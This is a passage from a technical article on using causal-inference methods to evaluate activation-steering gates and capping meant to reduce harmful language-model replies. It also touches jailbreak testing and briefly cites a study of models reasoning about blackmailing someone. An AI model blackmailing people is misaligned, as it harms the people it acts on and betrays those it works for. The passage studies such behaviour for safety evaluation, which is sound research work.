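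**An opportunity to steer.** The third row comes from neuroscience. *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics* (Loewinger, Levis and Pereira, 2024) studies experiments in which a laser may stimulate an animal's neurons only when the animal is in a certain state, such as approaching a lever. Since the design forbids stimulation in other states, the data can't show what stimulating at every moment would do. They can be used to compare stimulating whenever the design allows it with never stimulating. For a gate, the difference between these two rules is the product given earlier, the share flagged times the effect among flagged cases, or $0.125 \times 19.4 = 2.4$ points. The same formula holds within subgroups. The difference is $0.8 \times 30 = 24$ points among risky prompts and $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ points among safe ones, so nearly all the benefit comes from the risky tenth of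 the traffic.

With one decision per prompt, the effect of an opportunity equals the effect of the whole gate, but with many decisions they can differ. Loewinger and colleagues recommend reporting both the effect among flagged cases and the diluted effect. They compare these to two standard analyses of drug trials, one of patients who took the drug and one of everyone assigned to it. They also prove that if treatment changes nothing for anyone, the effect of an opportunity is zero. The converse is false, because a gate that never fires also has no effect, however powerful its vector.

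The comparison with **always steering** depends only on the prompts that the gate leaves unsteered. Steering them too would lower their harm rate by 1.17 points, and they make up 87.5% of the traffic, which gives the 1.0-point difference in the table. If steering never increases harm, steering every prompt will always look at least as safe as using any gate. In that case, a gate is worth using only for its other benefits, such as preserving good answers to harmless questions.

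In *PatchBench*, Canesse and colleagues gave CAST the same refusal vector and strength as their constant-steering method, so the gate is the main difference between the two. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST produced 88% as many extra refusals of harmful prompts as constant steering, but only 53% as many extra refusals of harmless neighbours.

**Random steering at the same rate.** Even those figures need a baseline, because any rule that steers less often will cost less. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, propose comparing a treatment rule with one that treats the same proportion of people at random. If $f$ is the rule, $X$ is what it knows about a case and $p_f$ is the share it treats, their measure is

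$$\tau_f = E\big[Y(f(X)) - p_f\,Y(1) - (1-p_f)\,Y(0)\big].$$

This simplifies to $p_f$ times the difference between the effect among treated cases and the average effect in the whole population. In the example, that is $0.125 \times (19.4 - 3.45) = 2.0$ points of harm prevented. Steering an arbitrary eighth of the prompts would have produced only 0.4 of the gate's 2.4 points, and the rest comes from using the condition to choose which prompts to steer.

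Imai and Li show that a rule can have a better average outcome than a rival and still do worse than chance. Suppose a second gate, applied to the same 1,000 prompts, flags 70 risky prompts and 730 safe ones. It prevents 24.7 harmful replies, slightly more than the first gate's 24.2, but steering 800 prompts at random would have prevented 27.6. The second gate does worse than chance because it flags a smaller share of risky prompts than of safe ones, and it beats the first gate only because it steers more prompts.

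For a gate that decides once per prompt, this baseline needs no new experiment if a paper reports the results of always steering and never steering, as many do. Steering a random share $p$ of prompts gives, on average, $p$ times the first result plus $1-p$ times the second. In Canesse and colleagues' data, a random rule that kept 88% of the benefit of always steering would also have kept 88% of the added refusals of harmless neighbours, and left about 54% of those neighbours unrefused. CAST left 70.8% unrefused, so its condition raised that share by about 17 percentage points at the same level of protection. This difference is more informative than either method's score alone.

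*Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) describes two designs for making the comparison on live traffic. The first assigns some cases to follow the rule and others to receive treatment at random, at the same rate. The second randomises treatment for every case and estimates afterwards how the rule would have performed. The second design can reduce the variance further because it uses every case for the same purpose, but it steers many harmless prompts and leaves some dangerous ones unsteered.

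Imai and Li also compare scores under a fixed budget, setting each threshold so that every rule treats the same share of cases. This would suit research on gates, where one method often looks safer than another only because it flags more cases. Averaging a score's advantage over random treatment across all budgets gives a single measure of how well the score ranks cases by their need for treatment.

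### Capping and the natural value of a treatment

Capping, unlike CAST, adjusts a quantity that the model has already computed, and statisticians treat this as a separate kind of intervention.

Haneuse and Rotnitzky (2013), in *Estimation of the effect of interventions that modify the received treatment*, began by asking whether longer lung cancer operations cause more complications. They consider what would happen if each operation were somewhat shorter than it would otherwise have been, for example by five minutes, and call such a rule a modified treatment policy. The usual approach would consider what would happen if every operation took, say, 100 minutes, which no hospital could arrange because it would have to prolong some operations and shorten others. An ordinary treatment rule assigns a dose based on a patient's characteristics, while a modified treatment policy also uses the dose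 the patient would have received anyway, known as the natural value.

*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto et al., 2023) classifies interventions by what they depend on. A static intervention depends on nothing, a dynamic one on a person's history, and a modified one on the natural value of the exposure as well. Under this classification, always steering is a static intervention, CAST is dynamic, and capping is modified.

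One of the standard examples has exactly the form of a cap. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, consider a rule that raises a person's daily exercise to 30 minutes if it would have been less and otherwise leaves it alone. If $a$ is the natural value, the two rules are

$$\text{exercise: } a \mapsto \max(a, 30), \qquad \text{capping: } a \mapsto \max(a, \tau),$$

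where $a$ in the second rule is the projection onto an assistant direction of length one.

Haneuse and Rotnitzky point out that many modified policies can't be carried out, even in principle. Nobody can make an operation last five minutes less than its natural duration, since that would require knowing the natural duration first. A program that caps activations doesn't have this problem, because it reads the projection before changing it. Researchers can therefore test a cap in a randomised experiment.

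When a cap acts repeatedly, "natural" needs a more careful definition. Díaz and colleagues define the natural value at time $t$ as the value that would occur if the intervention had operated up to the previous time and then stopped. For Qwen, whose cap covers layers 46 to 53, the natural projection at layer 47 is the one the model computes after the program has capped layer 46, rather than the one from an unsteered run. The capping code reads this same projection, so the definition applies unchanged.

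Some plausible gates would depend on more of the projection's history. For example, a designer might want the cap to start only after the projection has fallen below $\tau$ at ten tokens in a row. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) shows that Díaz and colleagues' formula fails for rules that depend on a sequence of natural values, and extends their estimators to cover such rules. The program would have to log each projection before changing it, because capped values are all at $\tau$ or above.

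Comparing replies with low projections to replies with projections near $\tau$, in conversations recorded without a cap, can mislead us about the cap's effect. The comparison relies on two assumptions behind modified policies that may not hold. The first is that all ways of arriving at a given value lead to the same outcome. Haneuse and Rotnitzky admit that this is doubtful for surgery, where a team can shorten an operation by five minutes in many ways. It is at least as doubtful for activations, because a cap moves an activation along one direction and leaves the others unchanged. An activation raised to $\tau$ therefore still differs from one that had that projection without a cap. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role leads to more harmful replies.

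The second assumption is positivity. Díaz and colleagues' version requires that any history that can occur with a given natural value can also occur with the modified value. A given model computes the same projection every time it reads the same text, so if the history is the full text, the natural value never varies and the condition fails wherever the cap would act. An analyst could restore some variation by summarising the text coarsely, but the omitted details would then influence both the projection and the reply. Lu and colleagues' correlation between projection and harm is a good reason to try capping, but it doesn't show how well capping will work.

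### The effect depends on the mix of prompts

The effect of a gate is an average over the states in which the model finds itself. If $s$ stands for a type of prompt,

$$E[Y(d)] - E[Y(\text{no steering})] = \sum_s P(s)\, P(\text{flagged}\mid s)\, E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid s, \text{flagged}].$$

The first factor describes the users, and the last two describe the gate and the vector. The table below uses the gate and vector from the earlier example and varies only the share of risky prompts.

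| Share of prompts that are risky | Harm, never steering | Harm with the gate | Reduction (points) | Reduction among flagged prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 30.5% | 18.5% | 12.0 | 28.3 |

The reduction in total harm varies by a factor of about 45, although steering works equally well on each type of prompt in every row. The effect among flagged prompts also changes, because most flags are false alarms when risky prompts are rare. Relative measures only partly remove this variation. Steering halves harm among flagged prompts in every row, but the gate reduces total harm by 17% in the first row and 39% in the last.

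The absolute reduction measured on a benchmark made up entirely of attacks will be larger than the reduction on ordinary traffic. It would be more useful to report the flagged share and the effect for each type of prompt, so that operators could calculate the overall effect for their own mix of prompts. The types must be narrow enough that steering works about equally well within each one. "Risky" is probably too broad for real traffic, because the same vector may have very different effects on a crude request for a weapon and a subtle role-play.

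Conversation topic is a natural way to divide traffic when estimating the effect of capping. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other language models playing the users. The tested models stayed in their usual range when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The same cap would therefore intervene more in an emotional support app than in a programming tool, and a trial in one setting wouldn't predict its effect in the other.

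Changes in the mix of prompts can also bias a comparison between the weeks before and after an operator installs a gate. Suppose the share of risky prompts doubles from 5% to 10% in the week of installation. The harm rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.5%, and the gate would seem to have failed even though it prevented more than a third of the harm that would otherwise have occurred that week.

### Counting costs and trusting the judge

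So far the outcome has been only harm, which favours steering everything. A fuller evaluation must also count the damage steering does, as the collapse of CAST's mathematics scores shows. Dawid and Didelez suggest handling side effects by simply redefining the outcome as the total loss.

Suppose steering ruins the answers to half of the safe prompts it is applied to, about as much damage as constant steering did to harmless neighbours in *PatchBench*. Per 1,000 prompts, the gate in the example then prevents 24.2 harmful replies and ruins 22.5 good answers, while always steering prevents 34.5 and ruins 450. Let one ruined answer count as $w$ harmful replies. The gate is better than never steering if $w$ is below about 1.08, and better than always steering if $w$ is above about 0.024. An operator who considers a harmful reply as bad as anything from one to forty ruined answers should therefore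 choose the gate. For catastrophic requests, where one harmful reply might outweigh thousands of ruined answers, always steering is better on the same numbers.

The choice of loss also affects the random baseline. When $w$ exceeds about 0.077, random steering does more harm than good, so the best random rule is to steer nothing. Imai and Li note that when a treatment is harmful on average, it is enough to compare the rule with no treatment.

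The automated judges that label replies as harmful also make mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' study, the judge's labels differed from a human's 8.4% of the time. Suppose a judge mislabels 8.4% of harmful replies and 8.4% of harmless ones, whether or not the program steered them. Errors of this kind make a good gate look weaker than it is. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the measured harm rates would be 14.1% without the gate and 12.1% with it. The absolute reduction would shrink only from 2.4 points to 2.0, but the relative reduction would drop from 35% to 14%, because most of the replies labeled harmful would be harmless.

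Errors that depend on steering are more dangerous, because they can produce a measured effect when the true effect is zero. If a vector made replies sound more cautious without changing what they disclose, and the judge missed one in five harmful replies when the tone was cautious, measured harm among flagged prompts would fall from 38.8% to 31.0% even though actual harm stayed the same.

Steering can change style. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma very strongly away from the assistant persona, both models began to write mystical, poetic prose. When they steered models toward it during jailbreaks, most replies still engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested organising boycotts instead of vandalism. This looks like a real improvement, but tone and substance changed together, so a judge might be responding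 to either. Very strong steering can also produce garbled text, which a judge will usually call harmless, so measuring only harm may make a broken model look safe.

Even if a judge usually agrees with humans overall, it could be less accurate on steered replies than on ordinary ones. To correct for this, people can label a random sample of replies from each version of the model without knowing which version wrote them. Their labels give an estimate of the judge's error rates for each version, which can be used to correct the measured harm. This takes more labels than studies usually collect. With 100 labelled replies per version and an error rate near 8%, the difference between the two error rates has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, more than three times the gate's effect on total harm in the example.

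## If the model can be run again, why estimate anything?

Statisticians needed a theory of treatment regimes because doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) points out that when a patient dies in hospital, nobody can know whether different care would have prevented the death, "because we cannot go back in time". But an engineer can rerun a language model from the same weights and text, with and without steering, and compare the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly notes that a researcher can ask a model the same question again and again, while "medical treatments cannot be undone". Since the statisticians' methods make up for being unable to rerun a case, it isn't obvious why engineers would need them.

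In much laboratory work, engineers can run the model again and don't need to estimate anything. The medical methods become necessary when re-running would require restoring something besides the model, such as a user's state of mind, or when it costs too much.

### Running both regimes on the same prompts

The simplest design runs each prompt $K$ times with the gate and $K$ times without it. Let $D_i$ be the difference between the two average outcomes for prompt $i$. The mean of these differences over $n$ prompts estimates the effect of the gate, and if the random draws are independent, its variance is

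$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\delta) + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}{K}\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the true effect on a prompt, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the average variances between rollouts of one prompt with and without the gate. More prompts reduce both terms, but more rollouts per prompt reduce only the second. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, the noise between rollouts is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

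A gate that decides once per prompt also allows a more precise estimate from the same number of replies. In the 1,000-prompt example, one reply per prompt under each regime gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points, for an effect of 2.4 points. The gate changes nothing for the 875 unflagged prompts, so an engineer could read all the scores first and use the same 2,000 replies on the 125 flagged prompts, eight per prompt under each regime. The margin would fall to about 0.7 points.

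### Branching at a flagged token

Re-running can also isolate the effect of steering at the moment when the gate acts:

1. Run the model until the first flagged token, and stop before the program steers.
2. Save the state. This includes the text, the gate's own memory (if it has any), and the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens.
3. Make two copies, and steer in only one of them.
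4. Sample many rollouts from each copy, judge the finished replies and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the effect of steering in that state. Confounding by indication can't arise, because the two branches have the same history. The engineer must still decide what happens after the branch, since that determines which effect is measured. For example, the program might steer only at this token, or the gate might resume in both branches.

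If the branches share a cache that they can all change, the steered branch could contaminate the unsteered one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes one safe arrangement, in which all branches read the same stored prefix but none can change it, and each branch gets its own cache for what follows. If the gate steered earlier in the reply, the state can't be restored from the text alone, because the cache also contains the effects of that steering.

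Researchers already use branching to study text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled replies from every token and found that a single token, sometimes just a punctuation mark, could change the final answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence of models' written reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Neither group steered activations, but the same design would work for a gate.

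A hundred rollouts per branch give only a rough answer. If about half the replies are harmful, the margin of error for the difference is 14 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 rollouts per branch. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on two small models that the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts.

Sampling many flagged states a few times each gives a more precise average effect than sampling a few states many times. Suppose the effect of steering varies between states with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the budget allows 2,000 rollouts per branch in total. With 100 rollouts from each of 20 states, the margin of error is about 9 points. With one rollout from each of 2,000 states, all from different prompts, it is about 3 points. When Macar and colleagues studied how a model judges résumés, they similarly generated 500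 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence.

### Grouping the errors by prompt

An experiment with 50 prompts, ten flagged tokens per prompt and 20 rollouts on each of two branches produces 20,000 replies, but only 50 independent cases. Rollouts from one prompt share its difficulty, and neighbouring branch points share most of their text. Treating the replies as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is.

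Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. If $D_i$ is the difference at branch point $i$, $g$ stands for a prompt and $n$ is the total number of branch points, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Each cluster should include everything with a common origin. In *PatchBench*, for instance, each original prompt and its 29 neighbours should form one cluster.

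### Matching the random draws

Two runs of the same prompt can differ by chance. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes this noise but also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a choice between two tokens determines whether a reply is harmful. If steering lowers the probability of the harmful token from 45% to 5%, greedy decoding shows no effect, because it picks the harmless token both times. A drop from 55% to 45% would appear to eliminate the harm completely. Miller therefore advises against making a model's sampling less random just to reduce noise.

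Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs differ with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of the two most likely tokens. On a public service, batch size varies with the load, and the company Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), identifies this as the main reason that repeated requests get different answers. Special software can make the runs identical bit for bit, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Without it, an engineer should run the unsteered branch twice to see how often the reply changes without an intervention.

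A third option is to keep the randomness but use the same random numbers in both runs, usually by setting the same seed. The two texts then stay identical until the gate first acts. They often still agree for a while afterwards, because similar probabilities and the same random number usually give the same token. Once a token differs, the runs continue from different texts and the pairing weakens.

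Sharing seeds doesn't change the average difference. It reduces the noise if the paired outcomes tend to go up and down together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_1 - Y_0) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_1) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0).$$

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared several language models in this way. Sharing random numbers cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% for very similar models, but hardly at all for very different ones. Sharing them should therefore help most when a gate acts late or gently.

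### Would this reply have been harmless?

Researchers can use paired runs to count how many replies steering rescued and how many it spoiled, as *ChainSearch* (2026) does in a study of steering on number puzzles. With random decoding, however, these counts depend on how the researcher paired the draws. Suppose again that harm depends on a choice between two tokens, and that steering lowers the probability of the harmful one from 60% to 30%. The "opposite" draws in the table use a random number $u$ for one run and $1-u$ for the other.

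| Random draws | Harmful only without steering | Harmful only with steering | Net reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Independent | 42% | 12% | 30 |
| Opposite | 60% | 30% | 30 |

All three pairings reproduce the model's probabilities exactly and give the same net effect, but "steering never spoils a reply" is true only in the first row. No amount of data can show which row is right, because the model's probabilities don't determine what would have happened to a particular reply.

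The Gumbel-max construction gives one definite answer to that question. It adds an independent random number $g_t$, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each token, and picks the token with the largest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + g_t).$$

This selects each token with exactly its probability $p_t$. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, works this way. Given a finished text, an algorithm can draw random numbers that would have produced it, then run the altered model with them. The result is a counterfactual text, which is what the altered model would have written with the same random numbers.

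Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, applied this to steering and to changes in a model's weights. One edit was supposed to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, about 55% had counterfactual versions that placed it in Rome, and unrelated details often changed too. This is useful for finding side effects, but Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals can be constructed in other ways.

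Oberst and Sontag give an example in which the choice of construction matters. Four outcomes, A to D, have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and an intervention changes these to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose B occurred without the intervention. One construction lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. If the order is A, B, C, D, the point that gave B would have given C under the intervention, but if the order is A, B, D, C, it would have given D. The Gumbel-max construction allows B or D but never C, because C became less likely while B's probability stayed the same. An operator can therefore report that a gate lowers the probability of harm by 30 percentage points, but the claim that "the gate would have prevented this reply" depends on an assumption that no experiment can check, unless the probability of harm with or without the gate is 0 or 1.

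### Two recent studies

Two studies from 2026 show careful paired designs in practice, although both steer at every token and neither uses a gate.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model while it wrote stories. They used a vector meant to produce more "social" events, such as changes in a relationship. For each of 100 seeds, they generated stories with no steering, with the vector added, with it subtracted, and with a random vector of the same size. At the second-highest strength, adding the vector raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 22), and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points.

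Jung and colleagues tested the result by flipping the signs of the paired differences at random many times and counting how often the average came out as large as the real one. If steering did nothing, the labels "steered" and "unsteered" would be interchangeable within a pair, so each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. They also kept broken stories in the analysis, scoring those with no events as zero. Steering caused some of the damage, so dropping those stories would have made the comparison unfair. The main weakness is that all the stories came from one prompt, "Write a long story", so the interval doesn't reflect how the effect varies between prompts.

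Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used greedy decoding to study why Llama 3.3 70B sometimes asks clarifying questions instead of answering. On 50 test prompts, the model asked clarifying questions 40% of the time at zero steering strength, 0% at one extreme and 86% at the other. The original replies came from a commercial service and the steered ones from a separate copy of the model, so the zero-strength run also served as a check on the software. Its labels matched those of the original replies on 48 of the 50 prompts.

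Another experiment removed the direction from the activations. Fourteen prompts stopped producing clarifying questions and two started. Jalal-Kamali used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts whose label changed. The probability of such a lopsided split by chance was 0.4%. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies but hardly changed the number of clarifying questions. A changed text is therefore weak evidence of a changed outcome, and researchers have to judge both replies.

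### Where re-running stops

Rerunning the model is most clearly limited when human users are involved. An engineer can restore the model to the moment before a refusal, but can't make the user forget having read it. Simulated users can replace real ones, but then the experiment measures the effect on simulated users. Replaying old messages, as in the long-conversation tests of capping, leaves out the user's reaction.

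Tool calls can also have lasting effects. An agent that edits files in a sandbox can start again from a saved copy, but one that has emailed a customer or placed an order can't. Even in a sandbox, long tasks are expensive to repeat. If finishing a task from a flagged step costs \$5, 770 rollouts in each of two branches cost \$7,700 for a single state.

Past interactions are harder to rerun because the operator may have retired the model or never saved the caches, and the users are no longer available. Exact replay is fragile even when the model is still available. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a fix that brings runs at different numerical precisions closer together but does not guarantee identical outputs. Fresh rollouts can still be used to estimate how the model responds to the recorded prompts, but effects that depended on the user's reaction have to be estimated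 from the records.

**Rare harms** are hard to find. Jalal-Kamali calculates that a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the same chance requires about 200,000 prompts. Extra rollouts don't help if the test set lacks the situations that lead to the harm. Live traffic may contain those situations. Once an operator has found and saved such a state, branching from it is an excellent way to study it.

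Comparing hundreds of candidate gates by rerunning the model multiplies the compute needed. *ChainSearch* varied the token position, the component of the model, the strength and two other settings, and each combination required new text. If gates turn steering on or off once per prompt and share a vector and a strength, the engineer can run every prompt with and without steering, then work out the result for any threshold from those two sets of replies. This doesn't work for token-level gates, because steering at one token affects whether the gate turns on at later tokens.

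### The cost of branching everywhere

Consider a 300-token reply in which the gate flags 30 tokens, spread evenly. On average 150 tokens remain after each flag. With 100 rollouts in each of two branches, the cost for one reply is

$$30 \times 2 \times 100 \times 150 = 900{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

For 1,000 prompts, this comes to 900 million tokens and 6 million replies to judge. A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second would need about 25 hours, which is practical for one gate and a small model, though the judging might cost more than the generation. Comparing only the two full regimes, with ten rollouts of each per prompt, would take 6 million tokens and 20,000 judgments. Real experiments reach a similar scale. Bigelow and colleagues used 1.77 billion tokens to branch through the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions on two models.

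They also found that pooling neighbouring positions made 30 rollouts per position about as informative as 100, because the chances of each final answer usually change slowly between a few sudden jumps. At the largest jumps, however, pooling did slightly worse than the raw data. This matters because a gate may well flag the tokens where the outcome is about to jump.

A simpler design is to branch at one randomly chosen flagged token per reply. With ten rollouts per branch, 1,000 prompts require 3 million tokens and 20,000 judgments. This estimates the average effect at a flagged token, but not the effect at each token separately. If we choose one branch at random and run only one rollout from it, the design becomes an ordinary randomised trial.

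### Which cases need the methods of medicine?

A developer who can run the model and is testing a gate on single replies doesn't need to estimate anything from records if the harm is common enough to appear in tests. They can use paired runs of whole regimes to decide whether to install the gate, and branch at a sample of flagged tokens to see whether the vector works when the gate applies it. The same is true for agents in a sandbox if the tasks are short. These developers still need the theory's definitions, because re-running removes confounding but doesn't determine which regimes to compare or what should happen after the branch.

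When the outcome depends on real users or on lasting actions, an operator sees only one course of events per conversation, as a doctor does with a patient. If the gate is still running, the operator can randomise some of its decisions. If only old records remain, any estimate has to rely on assumptions about how the gate made those decisions. Long agent tasks and large searches over token-level gates can be re-run, but using one set of randomised runs for many comparisons may take much less compute than re-running for each one.

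## What if one intervention changes the next decision?

A gate that acts more than once can influence its own later decisions. If steering calms a conversation at one turn, the score at the next turn may stay below the threshold, so the program doesn't steer that turn. Statisticians call this treatment-confounder feedback. The score is a confounder because it predicts harm and also determines which turns the program steers. The feedback arises because earlier steering changes the score.

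*Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) gives a medical example. Doctors give epoetin to people with kidney failure and choose the dose based on their haemoglobin. Haemoglobin also helps predict how the patient will fare, and it depends on earlier doses. A gate can have this problem only if it decides more than once, for example at every turn or token.

### A two-turn example

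Suppose a conversation has two turns, and the gate flags the first turn in half of all conversations. It also flags the second turn half the time, unless the program steered the first turn, in which case it flags the second only 20% of the time. Let $l_2$ be 1 if the second turn is flagged and $a_2$ be 1 if the program steers it. The chance that the conversation ends in harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.1 + 0.5\,l_2 - 0.2\,l_2 a_2.$$

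The table gives the result for four versions of the gate.

| Turns at which the gate may act | Second turns flagged | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.50 | 35.0% |
| First only | 35% | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.35 | 27.5% |
| Second only | 50% | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.50 | 25.0% |
| Both | 35% | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.35 | 20.5% |

The 35% in the second column is an average of two rates. When the gate may act at the first turn, the program steers half of the conversations at that turn. Of the steered conversations, 20% get a second flag, compared with 50% of the rest.

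The effects of acting at the two turns are not additive. Acting only at the first turn prevents 7.5 points of harm and acting only at the second prevents 10, but acting at both prevents 14.5 rather than 17.5. This is because steering at the first turn prevents some of the second-turn flags that later steering would otherwise have handled. The effect of acting at the first turn therefore depends on the gate at the second turn, and is 7.5 points if that gate is off and 4.5 points if it is on.

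### Adjusting for the later flag

Suppose an operator has records of such conversations, in which the program tossed a coin at each flagged turn to decide whether to steer. The operator wants to know what effect steering had at each turn.

Ignoring the second flag gives the wrong estimate of the effect of steering the second turn. In these records, harm follows 40% of steered second turns and about 23% of unsteered ones. The comparison is confounded by indication because only flagged turns get steered.

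The usual remedy is a regression that adjusts for the flag. It correctly estimates that steering a flagged second turn reduces harm by 20 points. But it gives a coefficient of zero for steering at the first turn, because harm in the formula above depends only on what happens at the second. Steering a flagged first turn actually lowers harm from 35% to 20% if the program doesn't steer the second. All of that benefit comes from preventing flags at the second turn, and the regression misses it by comparing only conversations with the same second-turn flag. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people who all caught the flu would similarly miss the infections the vaccine prevented.

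### When a hidden cause is present

In the example so far, adjustment hides a real effect. If something unrecorded influences both the second flag and the outcome, adjustment can also make a helpful intervention look harmful.

Suppose 2,000 conversations have a flagged first turn, and the program steers a random half of them at that turn and none at the second. Half of the users have hostile intent, which the log doesn't record. Steering the first turn lowers the chance of a second flag from 80% to 40% for hostile users and from 20% to zero for the others. The chance of harm is now 10%, plus 30 percentage points if the second turn is flagged and 20 percentage points if the user is hostile.

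| Second turn | Steered at first turn (hostile) | Harm | Not steered (hostile) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 (200) | 60.0% | 500 (400) | 56.0% |
| Not flagged | 800 (300) | 17.5% | 500 (100) | 14.0% |
| All | 1,000 (500) | 26.0% | 1,000 (500) | 35.0% |

Steering reduces harm by 9 points, as the bottom row shows. But among conversations with the same second flag, harm is 3.5 to 4 points higher in the steered ones. An analyst who adjusted for the flag would therefore conclude that steering increases harm.

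This happens because steering changes which users get the second flag. It eliminates false alarms, so any user who is flagged again is certainly hostile. It also suppresses the flag for many hostile users, so an unflagged user is more likely to be hostile than without steering. Among users with the same second flag result, the steered group therefore contains a larger share of hostile users than the unsteered group, even though the coin toss had made the two groups alike.

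Statisticians call the flag a collider because steering and intent both cause it. Selecting cases by a collider creates an association between its causes. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the same two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails for a confounder that earlier treatment has changed. Adjusting for the confounder blocks part of the treatment's effect and can introduce collider bias. Loewinger and colleagues describe both problems in brain-stimulation experiments, where earlier stimulation affects whether an animal approaches the lever again.

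More data doesn't remove the bias. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, works through an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV and two treatment decisions. The treatment has no effect on anyone's health, yet people treated both times score on average 13.3 points lower on a health scale than people treated neither time. Adjusting for the blood count that guided the second decision still leaves a gap of 8 points.

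### The g-formula

Robins published a solution in 1986, now called the g-formula. For a gate $d$ with two decisions, it is

$$E[Y(d)] = \sum_{l_1,\,l_2} P(l_1)\,P(l_2 \mid l_1, a_1)\,E[Y \mid l_1, a_1, l_2, a_2],$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the decisions that the gate would make for that history. The formula averages the recorded outcomes over all histories, and weights each history by how often it would occur under the gate. Ordinary adjustment weights the second flag by its overall frequency in the records. The g-formula uses the frequency that follows the gate's own first decision, so the benefit of preventing a flag stays in the answer.

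For the gate that acts at both turns, the calculation has three steps:

1. If the first turn is flagged, the program steers it, and harm is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16$.
2. If the first turn is not flagged, harm is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$.
3. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.205.

If the gate acts only at the first turn, the two cases give 0.20 and 0.35, which average 0.275. If it acts only at the second turn, both cases give 0.25. If it never acts, both give 0.35. All four results match the table.

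The formula also works when the operator doesn't know which users were hostile, because intent could affect the program's decisions only through the recorded flags. The recorded columns alone give a harm rate of $0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 17.5\% = 26\%$ with steering at the first turn and $0.5 \times 56\% + 0.5 \times 14\% = 35\%$ without it.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) lists every potential outcome for an imaginary group of 15,000 people with two exposures, so a reader can check the answer directly. Being exposed both times lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. A raw comparison suggests an increase of 12 percentage points and ordinary adjustment suggests no effect, but the g-formula gives both risks exactly.

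The formula needs positivity, which means that every history the gate would produce must occur in the records. It also needs what Dawid and Didelez call stability. After the same history, the next state must arise in the same way under the new regime as in the records. In their example, imposing extra home tutoring on a family may create pressures and expectations that wouldn't arise if the pupil had asked for it, so data on volunteers may mislead. For a gate, stability seems plausible as long as users see only the text of the replies. It could fail if a company announced the gate and users tried to get around it.

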